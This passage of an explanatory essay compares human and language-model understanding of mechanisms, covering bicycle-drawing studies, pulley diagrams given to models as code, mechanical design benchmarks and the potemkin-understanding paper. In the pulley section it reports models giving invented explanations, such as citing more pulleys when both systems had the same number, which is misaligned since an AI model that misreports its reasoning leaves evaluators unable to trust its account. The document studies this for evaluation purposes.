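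Lawson tested the idea of an outside memory by letting another 58 non-experts look at a real bicycle while they worked. Only 16% made a drawing error and 12% chose a wrong picture, which was not significantly worse than the experts. Some credited their own knowledge, even though the bicycle was in front of them. One commented, "I realised I knew more about bicycles than I thought."

People also forget things that have no mechanism to understand. Only one of 85 students in Blake and colleagues' main experiment drew the Apple logo perfectly, and 47% picked it out from eight versions. *Attention and Incidental Memory in Everyday Settings* (Castel, Nazarian and Blake, 2015) describes a study of people who worked in a university building. Most could not say where the nearest fire extinguisher was, but they typically found one in under five seconds when asked to look. One of the researchers had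 worked for 25 years in an office with an extinguisher inches from the doorknob and had never noticed it.

People can store such details when they have a reason to. Everyone the researchers tested again two months after the search remembered where the extinguisher was. In *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, people who studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute recalled it better than the familiar penny. Exposure alone helps much less. Among Lawson's non-experts, 71% of the younger women (average age 18) made a drawing error, as did 71% of the older women (average age 47), who had presumably had many more years to see bicycles.

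These findings limit how widely the idea of an outside memory applies. Ryan and Cohen (2001) objected to a later version of it, which O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, citing evidence that people do store visual information about objects and their relations, and use it to guide where they look next. Explaining the bicycle results requires only the weaker claim that people often fail to store details they have had no reason to attend to and can easily look up.

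Even this weaker claim does not fully explain the errors, because people can largely work out where a bicycle's chain goes from what the wheels have to do, whereas they can't work out which way the leaf on the Apple logo points. Someone who has forgotten the layout could still reject a chain round both wheels by asking what would happen when the front wheel turned to steer. Lawson had told the second group to think about steering before they drew, and half of them still got the chain wrong. The success of the people who could see a bicycle does not show that they understood it, since anyone can copy a chain without knowing why it goes there.

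However, Lawson goes too far in saying that so many people have "virtually no knowledge" of how bicycles function. About nine in ten non-experts put the pedals in a workable place. A person who draws the chain running from the pedals round both wheels understands that pedalling pulls the chain and that the chain turns a wheel, but has missed that a chain round the front wheel would interfere with steering.

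The participant who had not thought long enough about the front wheel may even have known enough to see the problem, but failed to put the facts together. Lawson, an experienced scuba diver, made this kind of mistake when she jumped into a harbour carrying three people's lead weight belts and sank at once. She knew that the belts were heavy and that her own was enough to make her barely buoyant, but she connected these facts only when she was in the water.

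The two readings therefore explain different parts of the result. Poor memory for the layout explains why people had to work out where the chain goes. Their failure to work it out suggests that they lacked some causal knowledge or did not use what they had. A tester could separate memory from causal reasoning by leaving a bicycle in view and asking what would happen if its chain also ran round the front wheel. Someone who had merely forgotten the layout should be able to answer, but copying the bicycle in view would not supply the answer.

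## How language models do on pulley diagrams and bicycle drawings

Language models have an advantage over Lawson's participants because their training text describes bicycles in great detail. A correct answer about where the chain goes may be recalled from that text, so correct answers about familiar devices are hard to interpret. Pulleys make a better test because a small change to the path of a rope can alter what a system does while hardly changing how it looks.

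### Why counting pulleys misleads

A pulley system lets a person lift a heavy load with a smaller force. Its mechanical advantage is the distance the person pulls the rope divided by the distance the load rises. In an ideal system, with no friction or stretch, this ratio equals the weight of the load divided by the force needed to lift it.

Suppose a crate weighing 600 newtons (a mass of about 60 kilograms) hangs from a movable pulley. A rope runs from a hook in the ceiling down to this pulley, round it, back up over a second pulley on the ceiling, and down to someone's hand. Two stretches of rope hold the crate up, and the tension *T* is the same all along the rope, so

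2*T* = 600 newtons, and *T* = 300 newtons.

The person pulls with half the crate's weight, so the mechanical advantage is 2. Raising the crate by one metre shortens both stretches of rope by a metre, which means the person has to pull in two metres.

A third pulley, bolted to the wall, would let the person pull from across the room. The crate would still hang from two stretches of rope and the advantage would still be 2, because the new pulley, like the one on the ceiling, only redirects the pull. Someone on a platform above the crate could pull the rope straight up without either of these pulleys, again with an advantage of 2.

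An advantage of 2 is therefore possible with one, two or three pulleys. Counting the stretches of rope that hold up the load reliably gives the advantage in a system like this. Counting pulleys is easier and often comes close, since systems with a higher advantage tend to have more of them, but it gives 3 instead of 2 for the person pulling from across the room.

### Three studies with pulley diagrams

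In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) used pulleys to test whether language models have world models, which are internal representations of things and their relations, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board. They wrote their diagrams in TikZ, a language for drawing figures, and gave the models only the code. The code describes a pulley as a circle with a position and a radius, so a model has to work out from the numbers which rope goes around which pulley.

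In the first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 diagrams, five times each. The diagrams came from ten basic systems, two for each advantage from 1 to 5, with varying numbers of redirecting pulleys. Robertson and Wolff also varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness, none of which affects mechanical advantage. They also added code for stray parts that belonged to no system.

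GPT-4o did best, with 26.1% of its answers correct. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images scored between 23.1% and 23.7%. A model that answered "2" every time would have scored 20%, so all four did only slightly better than that.

The wrong answers still followed a pattern. GPT-4o's average estimates rose with the true advantage, which accounted for 42% of their variation, compared with 4% for the weakest model. Most of this relationship seems to have come from counting pulleys. When Robertson and Wolff analysed all the features together, the number of pulleys was the strongest predictor of every model's estimates. The true advantage had a clear positive effect only on GPT-4o's estimates, and that effect was less than a third as large as the effect of the pulley count. Ceiling height and rope thickness had no detectable effect, and the pulley count that predicted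 the estimates excluded stray pulleys. The models had evidently distinguished the relevant parts of the diagram from the irrelevant ones, but then relied on the number of pulleys instead of working out how the rope was arranged.

The second study tested whether the models responded to the arrangement of the parts at all. Each of 30 working systems appeared next to a random jumble with the same number of pulleys, weights, human figures and lines of code. The models had to choose the one with the greater mechanical advantage. On average they chose the working system 80.7% of the time, with Claude 3 Opus at 92.0% and GPT-4o, the best model in the first study, at 71.3%.

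The reasons the models gave were often invented. In one typical answer, GPT-4 correctly chose the working system "because it has more pulleys and a longer path for the rope". Both systems had three pulleys, and rope length does not affect mechanical advantage. The choice was correct because the other system could not lift anything. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had some internal representation of the systems that their written reasoning did not use.

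The wording of the question may have encouraged these inventions, because asking which system has the greater advantage implies that both work. But the two systems had the same number of pulleys, so a difference in that number cannot have decided the answer. The self-explanation was therefore both false and unfaithful to how the model chose, yet an evaluator who checked only the choice would have marked the answer correct.

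A model could also do well in the second study without following the rope, by picking the system with tidier coordinates, because the other system's parts were scattered at random. Robertson and Wolff's third study removed this cue by rearranging each working system so that its parts were still connected but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. For example, a rope could run neatly over every pulley and end at the ceiling, while the crate hung from a separate hook. The two systems again had the same number of parts and lines of code. Two of the original models were no longer available, so the study tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

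The models averaged 50.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3 Opus fell from 92.0% in the second study to 46.3%, and GPT-4o from 71.3% to 55.3%. GPT-4o's score was just high enough to be statistically significant, so Robertson and Wolff checked whether it had understood some of the pairs. If it had, it should have got the same pairs right whether the working system was on the left or the right. It showed no such consistency, as the correlation between its accuracy in the two arrangements was −0.28, which was not significant. Favouring one side for a given pair would also make the correlation negative.

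The third study is the most informative because models could not use the number of pulleys or the tidiness of the diagram as a substitute for mechanistic understanding. A model had to follow the rope from the hand to the load and work out whether pulling the rope would move the load, which is the kind of what-if question that Woodward's condition calls for. The first two studies showed that the models could still extract a good deal from the diagrams, which would have been easy to miss from the third study alone.

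The result doesn't show whether the models lacked knowledge of pulleys or could not reconstruct the layout from coordinates. A person who understands pulleys might also fail if she had only the TikZ code and couldn't sketch the diagram. Robertson and Wolff did not test people on the same code or give the models rendered pictures, either of which would have helped separate the two explanations.

The study also used older models, from 2023 and 2024, which developers had not yet trained to write long reasoning traces before answering. Robertson and Wolff keep the diagrams private to prevent them from ending up in training data, but will share them with researchers who ask. The study is best read as a record of how those models failed, and its design would be worth repeating with current ones.

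### Newer models and other mechanisms

Tests on other mechanical problems suggest that newer models have improved a great deal. *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems* (2025) describes a question from an MIT engineering course in which a heavy ball rests on a hinged beam. A rope runs from the ball over a pulley and down to the beam, so the solver has to account for the same tension at both ends. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes a reasoning trace, solved the problem from a picture in about 85% of attempts. That is impressive compared with the scores on the TikZ diagrams, but it is only one problem, and textbooks teach a standard method for solving problems of its kind.

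Some what-if questions about mechanisms also reduce to arithmetic. In a trial described in *GenOlympiad* (2026), image generators had to draw three meshing gears with 10, 20 and 40 teeth after the smallest had turned once. Each gear had a red tooth that started at the top. The second gear makes half a turn, which puts its red tooth at the bottom, and the third makes a quarter turn, which puts its red tooth at the side. GPT-Image-2 drew this correctly, but Seedream did not. *GenOlympiad* nevertheless warns that a task is weak if words can describe the final picture, because a system can calculate the result and then draw from a simple description. A system that works out the right ratio has applied a rule about gears correctly, but it doesn't need to follow the motion from part to part to do so.

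*The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026), a benchmark of knot diagrams, compares how well models recognise what is in a diagram with how well they work out what happens when someone manipulates it. Four commercial models that accept images each attempted 14 tasks. They still had difficulty following a line through a picture, and did no better than chance in 15 of the 56 model-task pairs. Longer reasoning helped but did not close the gap. Tracing a knot's strand through its crossings resembles tracing a rope through pulleys, although a knot has no load to lift.

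A model that misreads a picture can give a wrong answer even when it states the right principle. *PhysicsMind* (2026) describes a question about an object hanging from a pivot. Several models correctly stated that the object will turn until its centre of mass is directly below the pivot, but gave the wrong direction of rotation because they had misjudged where the mass was. The fault may lie in how they read the picture rather than in their grasp of the rule, even though the result looks like an explanation-application gap. A tester could check this by describing the position of the mass in words.

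In *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems*, Ansah, Banerjee and Ghimire (2026) tried to separate mistakes of this kind from mistakes in reasoning. They used 30 practice problems for the Bennett test, which employers use to assess job candidates' mechanical aptitude. The problems come with pictures and need hardly any calculation. The study appeared online in August 2026, but the researchers wrote it for a 2025 workshop and tested two small models from that period, Google's Gemma-3 (about 4 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-VL (about 7 billion).

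| Result on 30 problems | Gemma-3 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 9 | 12 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, missed or misread picture | 7 | 6 |

Gemma-3 got 11 of 30 problems right (37%) and Qwen-VL got 14 (47%). These are poor scores for a multiple-choice test. Guessing would get about 10 right if every problem had three options, as several published examples do. About two-thirds of the errors came from reasoning rather than missed details in the picture, although the two are hard to tell apart when the only evidence is the model's own written explanation.

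In one gear problem, a correct rule led to a wrong answer. A middle gear drives two small gears of equal size, one on each side, and a larger wheel A is fixed to the left-hand one. The question was whether A or the right-hand gear B turns faster. They turn at the same speed, because A turns with the small gear it is fixed to. Both models chose B. Gemma-3 explained that a large gear makes a smaller one turn faster. This is true when the two mesh, so someone who read only the rule would have found nothing wrong with it, but A and B do not touch.

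Qwen-VL made the opposite kind of mistake on a question about three water wheels in a river, each hit at a different place by a jet of water falling from a pipe. It correctly chose the wheel that would turn fastest, but explained that the water hitting this wheel had more time to speed up. The jet helps because it lands where it pushes the wheel in the same direction as the river does. Qwen-VL's explanation would lead to wrong answers if the pipes were raised or moved sideways.

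Larger models also make errors with engineering figures. *MechReason* (2026) contains about 12,000 questions drawn from mechanical engineering papers, many of which require combining several figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 62.89% correctly. Most failures came from broken chains of reasoning, misread evidence and lost detail rather than simple fabrication. These questions are much harder than the Bennett problems, so we can't measure how far models have improved by comparing scores on the two.

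Models do much better when a mechanism is described in words. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, gave models written descriptions of devices such as pendulums, slider-cranks and Newton's cradles, and asked them to write code that simulates each one. A program then compared each result with an expert's version, checking the connections between parts, the parts' properties, and the motion of the whole device. On 1,000 tasks with rigid parts, Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check 91.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 86.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 got the connections between parts right in 99.2% of cases. Models released in 2026 consistently did better than earlier ones.

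The best models were less reliable with flexible parts, for which they first had to construct the exact shape. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 65.4% of these assemblies and GPT-5.2 completed 59.6%. In one task, models had to stand a table on the ground after defining the table's position by the middle of the tabletop. The table has to be raised by the height of its legs plus half the thickness of the top, and many models left out the half thickness.

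Such errors can be hard to spot. About 17% of the rigid-device simulations from the eight best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) ran without reporting an error but were physically wrong. People make these errors too. When Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the tasks that the best models had failed, they found about as many human mistakes in the task descriptions and experts' solutions as the best model made on the rigid devices.

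This task differs from the one in the third pulley study, where performance was around chance, so getting the connections right in nearly every case may not be as large an improvement as it seems. The descriptions state where each part goes and how it joins the others, and the simulation program works out the motion. The model has to turn one precise description into another, without predicting whether the device will work.

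Asking a model to invent the device comes closer to that. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) had models build machines from standard parts in a physics game, and the strong models produced recognisable machines that sometimes worked. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder version in which models also design the parts. Its 46 tasks range from clamps to alarm clocks and coin sorters. A design succeeds only if it performs the whole function in a physical simulation. For example, a gripper that picks up an object but leaves it where it blocks the next grasp would fail.

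Four models from 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6) had one attempt at each task, with up to three hours to test and revise the design. Between them, the models solved 34 of the 46 tasks. All four solved most of the simple mechanisms, while Fable 5.1, the strongest, solved five of the 15 most complex. They did worst on mechanisms that depend heavily on contact, such as those with parts that catch, slide or lock. Grok 4.6 solved 36 tasks when it had up to eight attempts and could consult its earlier ones.

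This is clear evidence that current models can produce working mechanisms, since a good description or picture would not have been enough to solve the tasks. It is harder to say how much of this success reflects understanding, because the models also received feedback from the simulation on what had gone wrong. When they received only the requirements and had to devise their own tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 8 tasks instead of 22, and Grok 4.6 solved 10 instead of 19. Astra's first designs evidently often had faults that it did not foresee but could correct after seeing how they failed. Human engineers also learn from prototypes, so relying on feedback does not count against the models as designers, but it does mean that the final success rate overstates how well they predict a mechanism's behaviour before trying it.

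Zhang and colleagues also found that models good at producing realistic 3D shapes were not always good at functional design. The models made little use of rendered images while they worked, and could solve many tasks without any images. A drawing that looks right is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can design something that works, and this caveat applies to the best-known test of how models draw a machine.

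### A pelican on a bicycle

In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison began asking language models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a model that writes only text can produce a drawing. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) explained that he liked pelicans and doubted that such a file already existed for a model to copy.

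The first 16 models did badly. One of the better-known models drew two circles joined by a triangle. Willison wrote in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (November 2025) that few models had yet drawn even the right shape of bicycle, though GPT-5 had drawn one with all the right pieces. By the following spring, results varied widely. Willison praised the frame and chain drawn by a model small enough to run on a laptop, but another model left out the front part of the frame and a third drew the bicycle upside down.

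Since September 2026, most of the leading models Willison has tried have drawn a good bicycle. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drew a correct frame with the chain in the right place, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra also drew accurate frames. In November 2026, however, he remarked that a bicycle by the Chinese model GLM-5.4 had an odd bar at the front and "doesn't look like it would steer". Many of Lawson's participants drew frames with the same problem.

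Willison is one person looking at a few drawings from each model, and he does not score them. Castillo ran a larger version in July 2026 to find out whether companies were training their models for this prompt (*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, 2026). He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models each draw every combination three times, for a total of 1,008 images. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each image from 1 to 5.

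There was little sign that models had been specially trained to draw a pelican on a bicycle. That combination came 42nd out of 48, and no model drew it significantly better than expected from its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles. However, the comparison could have missed small effects, and it could not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw SVGs in general, as Willison says Google has. If such a model draws better bicycles, that may be due more to practice at drawing than to any knowledge of how a bicycle works.

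Bicycles were among the vehicles the models drew worst. The judge model flagged a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle images, a higher error rate than either group of Lawson's non-experts had in their drawings. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that these models know less about bicycles than people do.

Castillo did not compare the judge's ratings with a person's or test whether it gave the same drawing the same rating twice, and acknowledges that none of the numbers mean much if the model can't judge drawings reliably. The judge also seems to have penalized most faults only lightly, since it gave just 5% of the bicycles a 1 or 2.

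The drawings are also cartoons with a rider. A whale may cover half the bicycle's frame, and an artist who knows how pedals work may leave one out because a wing would hide it. Lawson's participants had no rider to draw, started from a partial sketch, and could see what they were drawing. A model that writes SVG code has to get the coordinates right without seeing the result, unless someone shows it the image.

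Omitting a part is different from drawing a mechanism that could not work. Castillo's judge checked for matching wheels, a frame that reached both axles, handlebars, a seat and pedals. A bicycle without a seat, which someone could still ride standing up, would fail this check, while one with its chain around both wheels could pass because the chain was not on the list. Lawson, by contrast, did not count a missing frame as an error but did count a chain that would interfere with the steering.

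A few experiments have tested image generators on the functions of a bicycle's parts. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), a generator correctly labelled the parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground. When the prompt asked for the parts you push with your feet to be orange, three attempts failed to show both pedals. When asked for a bicycle with no wheels, the generator drew one with a front wheel. These prompts test only functional understanding, so a generator could pass them by linking feet with pedals, without representing what the pedals turn.

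### A bicycle test for models and people

Nobody appears to have given language models the bicycle test that Lawson gave people. It would not be difficult, and most of the materials already exist.

A model would start with Lawson's partial sketch, as both an image and SVG code, and add the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain, but no pelican. Lawson's separate symbols for each part would help here too, because a scorer wouldn't have to guess whether a stray line is a chain or a bar of the frame. The model should also be able to see its finished drawing and correct it, as a person with a pencil can.

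The tester would next ask the model to choose between four pictures for each part. This step helped Lawson rule out poor drawing skill, and with models it would help rule out trouble with coordinates. If a model draws the chain in the wrong place but picks the right picture, the mistake probably lies in its drawing rather than its knowledge of where the chain goes. A model may also misread the pictures, so the tester should offer the four options in words too, and change their order between runs in case the model favours a particular position.

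The model would then explain in words how pedalling moves the bicycle and how the rider steers. It should do this in a separate conversation, because the explanation might otherwise help with the drawing. This step, the main addition to Lawson's procedure, would show whether a model that correctly explains steering also draws a bicycle that can steer. The potemkin benchmark similarly compares a model's definition of a concept with its use of it. A new group of people should also do all three tasks, because Lawson's participants did not have to write an explanation.

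The same scorers should mark all the drawings without knowing whether a person or a model made them. They should count the frame, pedal and chain errors that Lawson counted, and record missing parts separately. A judge model could take over the marking once someone has shown that it agrees with the human scorers about as often as they agree with each other.

Collecting 81 drawings from one model would not be equivalent to testing 81 people, because the drawings would mainly show how consistent that model is. A result for models in general would require testing many models, and even these would not be fully independent samples, since several would share much of their training data.

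A more serious problem is that a model could pass from memory. Pictures of bicycles are easy to find, and Lawson's paper and her page about it both show the common mistakes and are online. Current models that draw accurate frames would probably do well on the standard version, but it would be hard to tell whether they understood the mechanism or remembered the answer. A test can address this as Robertson and Wolff did in their third study, by keeping the familiar appearance and changing what makes the mechanism work.

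For example, the tester could describe a bicycle that steers with its back wheel, while its front wheel always points straight ahead, and ask for the frame, pedals and chain to be added. The chain should now go round the pedals and the front wheel, and no rigid bar should keep the back wheel from steering. Someone who remembers what bicycles look like but doesn't understand why the chain normally goes to the back wheel would still put it there.

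## Whether models can apply the concepts they explain

A model shows an explanation-application gap when it explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it, as it would if it explained steering and then drew a bicycle that could not steer. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap using concepts such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined nearly every concept correctly but often failed to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person who could define the concepts so well would fail in this way, but they did not test any people.

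### Why a short exam can test a person

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For example, a student who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get both the definition and her own haiku wrong, so a teacher can find the mistake with a question or two.

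They state this formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*⋆, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might hold, including the student's. Someone could also write down a function that matches *f*⋆ except that it rejects any haiku containing the word "snow". That function is not in *F*ₕ, because nobody would come to believe it.

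A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that distinguishes understanding a concept from every way humans might misunderstand it. If a human interpretation *f* in *F*ₕ matches the correct interpretation *f*⋆ on every string in *S*, then *f* = *f*⋆. A person who gets the whole keystone set right must therefore understand the concept.

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the whole keystone set right but *f* ≠ *f*⋆. Each string on which the two functions differ is called a potemkin, after the facades known as Potemkin villages. A model that followed the snow rule could define a haiku perfectly and still have potemkin understanding. If models can hold interpretations that people never hold, a high score on an exam written for people does not show that a model understands the subject, though it still predicts how the model will score on similar questions.

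The paper opens with an example about the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly. But when asked to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", it chose "soft", which does not rhyme with "out". When asked about the two words, it seemed to recognise that they do not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

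A careless person might choose "soft", though. It sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", and someone filling the blank quickly could match the nearest line endings and forget the rhyme scheme. The formal definition does not allow for such slips, because it uses a function, which always gives the same answer to the same string. Taken literally, it implies that a poet who miscounts the syllables in one haiku does not understand haiku.

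### Thirty-two concepts

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each defined all 32, and Mancoridis and colleagues judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then measured how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

In the classification task, the models had to classify five genuine and five false examples of each literary technique and game theory concept. For the biases, they read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had to say whether the writer showed a particular bias. In the generation task, they had to write an example that met extra requirements, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that included the word "gravity". In the editing task, they had to change or complete an example so that it did, or did not, fit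 the concept.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues double it, because guessing would get half of the answers right:

potemkin rate = 2 × error rate.

The overall rate of 0.55 for classification therefore means that models gave the wrong answer 27.5% of the time. Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model answers each question either reliably or at random. If it answers 45% of the questions reliably and the other 55% at random, it will get half of that 55% wrong, which is 27.5% of the total. The rates for generating and editing, both 0.40, are ordinary error rates.

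| Model | Classifying: potemkin rate | Classifying: errors | Generating: errors | Editing: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
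| All seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The models made fewer errors in classification than in the other tasks, but their potemkin rate was highest there. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse and harder to interpret, but then halves the rates for all three tasks, although only the classification rates need halving. The version in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

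Some of the errors may reflect a different reading of the example rather than a misunderstanding of the concept. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the bias examples. A calculation settles whether a game theory example is genuine. For the biases, the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists on questions such as whether the writer of a post was showing "naive cynicism" towards a girlfriend.

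By contrast, examples in game theory were easy to check but had to meet demanding requirements. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To show that it could apply this concept, a model had to construct a three-by-three game with an exact number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind. They may have known what the concepts meant but been unable to satisfy several conditions at once.

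One possible requirement for symmetric games, that no number may appear twice across both players' payoffs, appears to be impossible to meet, because players who make the same choice in a symmetric game receive the same payoff. This could have affected only one of each model's nine generating tasks in game theory, so it cannot explain the overall result.

Simpler failures are more convincing. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a third side to go with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that was not between 5 and 9. It also explained what an uncle is, then wrongly identified an uncle and nephew in a family of a mother, her three children and a daughter-in-law.

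Mancoridis and colleagues recognised that a single definition may be too short a test, since a teacher would also want to see a student use a formula a few times. They therefore calculated how often a model that had defined a concept correctly went on to classify ten examples correctly in a row. In the conference version of the paper, the average was 0.19, rising to 0.40 for models that had also classified four earlier examples correctly. They call this a modest gain, but ten in a row is a strict standard. A model that was right 91% of the time, with independent answers, would meet it only about 39% of the time. Adding a few applications to the definition therefore seems to have made the test considerably better.

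### Models that mark their own answers

The second part of the study needed no human markers. Mancoridis and colleagues first asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether they fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. (The paper doubles these figures as well.)

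A longer procedure started with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then marked both versions. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a potemkin when the model rejected an answer it had written to be correct or accepted one it had written to be wrong. This happened 31% of the time overall, which they doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62. The percentage ranged from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

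Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer has misunderstood the concept, either in answering or in marking, and that the procedure misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote one about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. The two people share great-great-grandparents, so the answer was right and the mistake was in the marking.

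The argument shows that something went wrong each time, but not that the model misunderstood the concept. For instance, if the supposed mistake left the answer correct, a model that accepted the answer would be marking accurately, but the procedure would still count a potemkin. The instructions also required the model to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so a strict marker could reject a correct answer because of a clumsy sentence. The 31% is better read as a rate of inconsistency, some of which comes from misunderstanding.

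The two measures of self-agreement also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the most inconsistent models when it judged its own examples but had the lowest rate in the longer procedure. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fairly consistent about its examples but had the highest rate. If both measured how coherent a model's concepts are, their rankings should be more similar.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark failures come from incoherent concepts as well as wrong ones. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, since its answers were often inconsistent with each other. The conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, because its answers were inconsistent on only 2% of its own examples, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks. It may have represented the concepts consistently but incorrectly, or it may have had trouble with the editing instructions.

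### Would people do better?

The claim that a correct definition is a keystone is about people, but the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks were too hard for anyone by printing a set of failures that they say a person who understood the concept would not make. They chose those examples to illustrate the point, though, and it would be easy to compile a similar list of silly mistakes by people who had defined the concepts correctly.

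The LessWrong critique objects that students pass exams by memorising definitions and familiar types of problem without understanding them. It still tentatively suggests that people would make fewer errors than the models, which seems likely for questions such as the one about the triangle but less obvious for Reddit posts. People also fail to use what they know. Many of Lawson's participants had ridden bicycles for years and still drew the chain round both wheels.

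A fair comparison between people and models would also have to account for who passes the definition stage. Most people cannot define anacoluthon (a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence). Those who can have probably studied rhetoric and marked up many examples. They might do better on the applications because of that training, even though many other people could memorize the definition in a minute. The models defined nearly everything, so the researchers could infer little from a correct definition about what each model had learned.

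Asking each question several times would help distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding. If a model gives "soft" once and "shout" on the next nine attempts, it has slipped. If it gives a word that rhymes with the wrong line every time, and does so in other poems, it has probably misunderstood the scheme or cannot use it. The ABAB example looks more like a slip, since GPT-4o evidently had the information to reject its own answer. A slip is still a failure to apply the concept, but it is a different fault from not understanding rhyme.

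### Scores after 2025

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models from 2026, and the original figures may be out of date. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks. No model from the three companies had reached 80% on 25 of them, but only two of those 25 dated from before 2024. Deveci and Ataman warn that some of this progress may come from test questions that leaked into training data. The potemkin benchmark's questions and answers are public, so they could leak too.

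Models have improved quickly on a related kind of test. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch, 2026) checks whether a model reports what a graph shows when it contradicts expectations. The best score rose from 9% in March 2025 to about 73% in June 2026. Couch thinks a human data scientist would score close to 100%. A model that gives the expected answer instead of reading the graph resembles one that recites a definition instead of using it, although models in this test do not have to explain a concept first.

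*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, provides more direct evidence. It uses sets of questions that require the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. This reduces the problem that questions asking a model to apply something are often harder for reasons unrelated to application. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), for example, compares how accurately models identify what a character in a story believes with how accurately they predict what the character will do. The prediction also requires common sense and knowledge of the situation, so a model could understand the belief and still get the prediction wrong.

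None of the eight models in *KLEAR* did better at the highest level of application than at the middle one. When the researchers gave the models the knowledge they needed, all but one scored between 83.3% and 100% at the middle level. At the highest level, accuracy was still between 62.7% and 94.3%, and it rose by another 2.9 to 15.3 points when the researchers also explained how the knowledge applied to the question. Being given the relevant facts was evidently not enough for some models, though little of the gap remained for the best one.

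Smaller models can still have a wide gap between describing a correct strategy and carrying one out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on Hotelling markets, in which competing sellers choose where to set up. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. Under one way of structuring its reasoning, the newer GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out equally often, which the paper says fully closed the gap.

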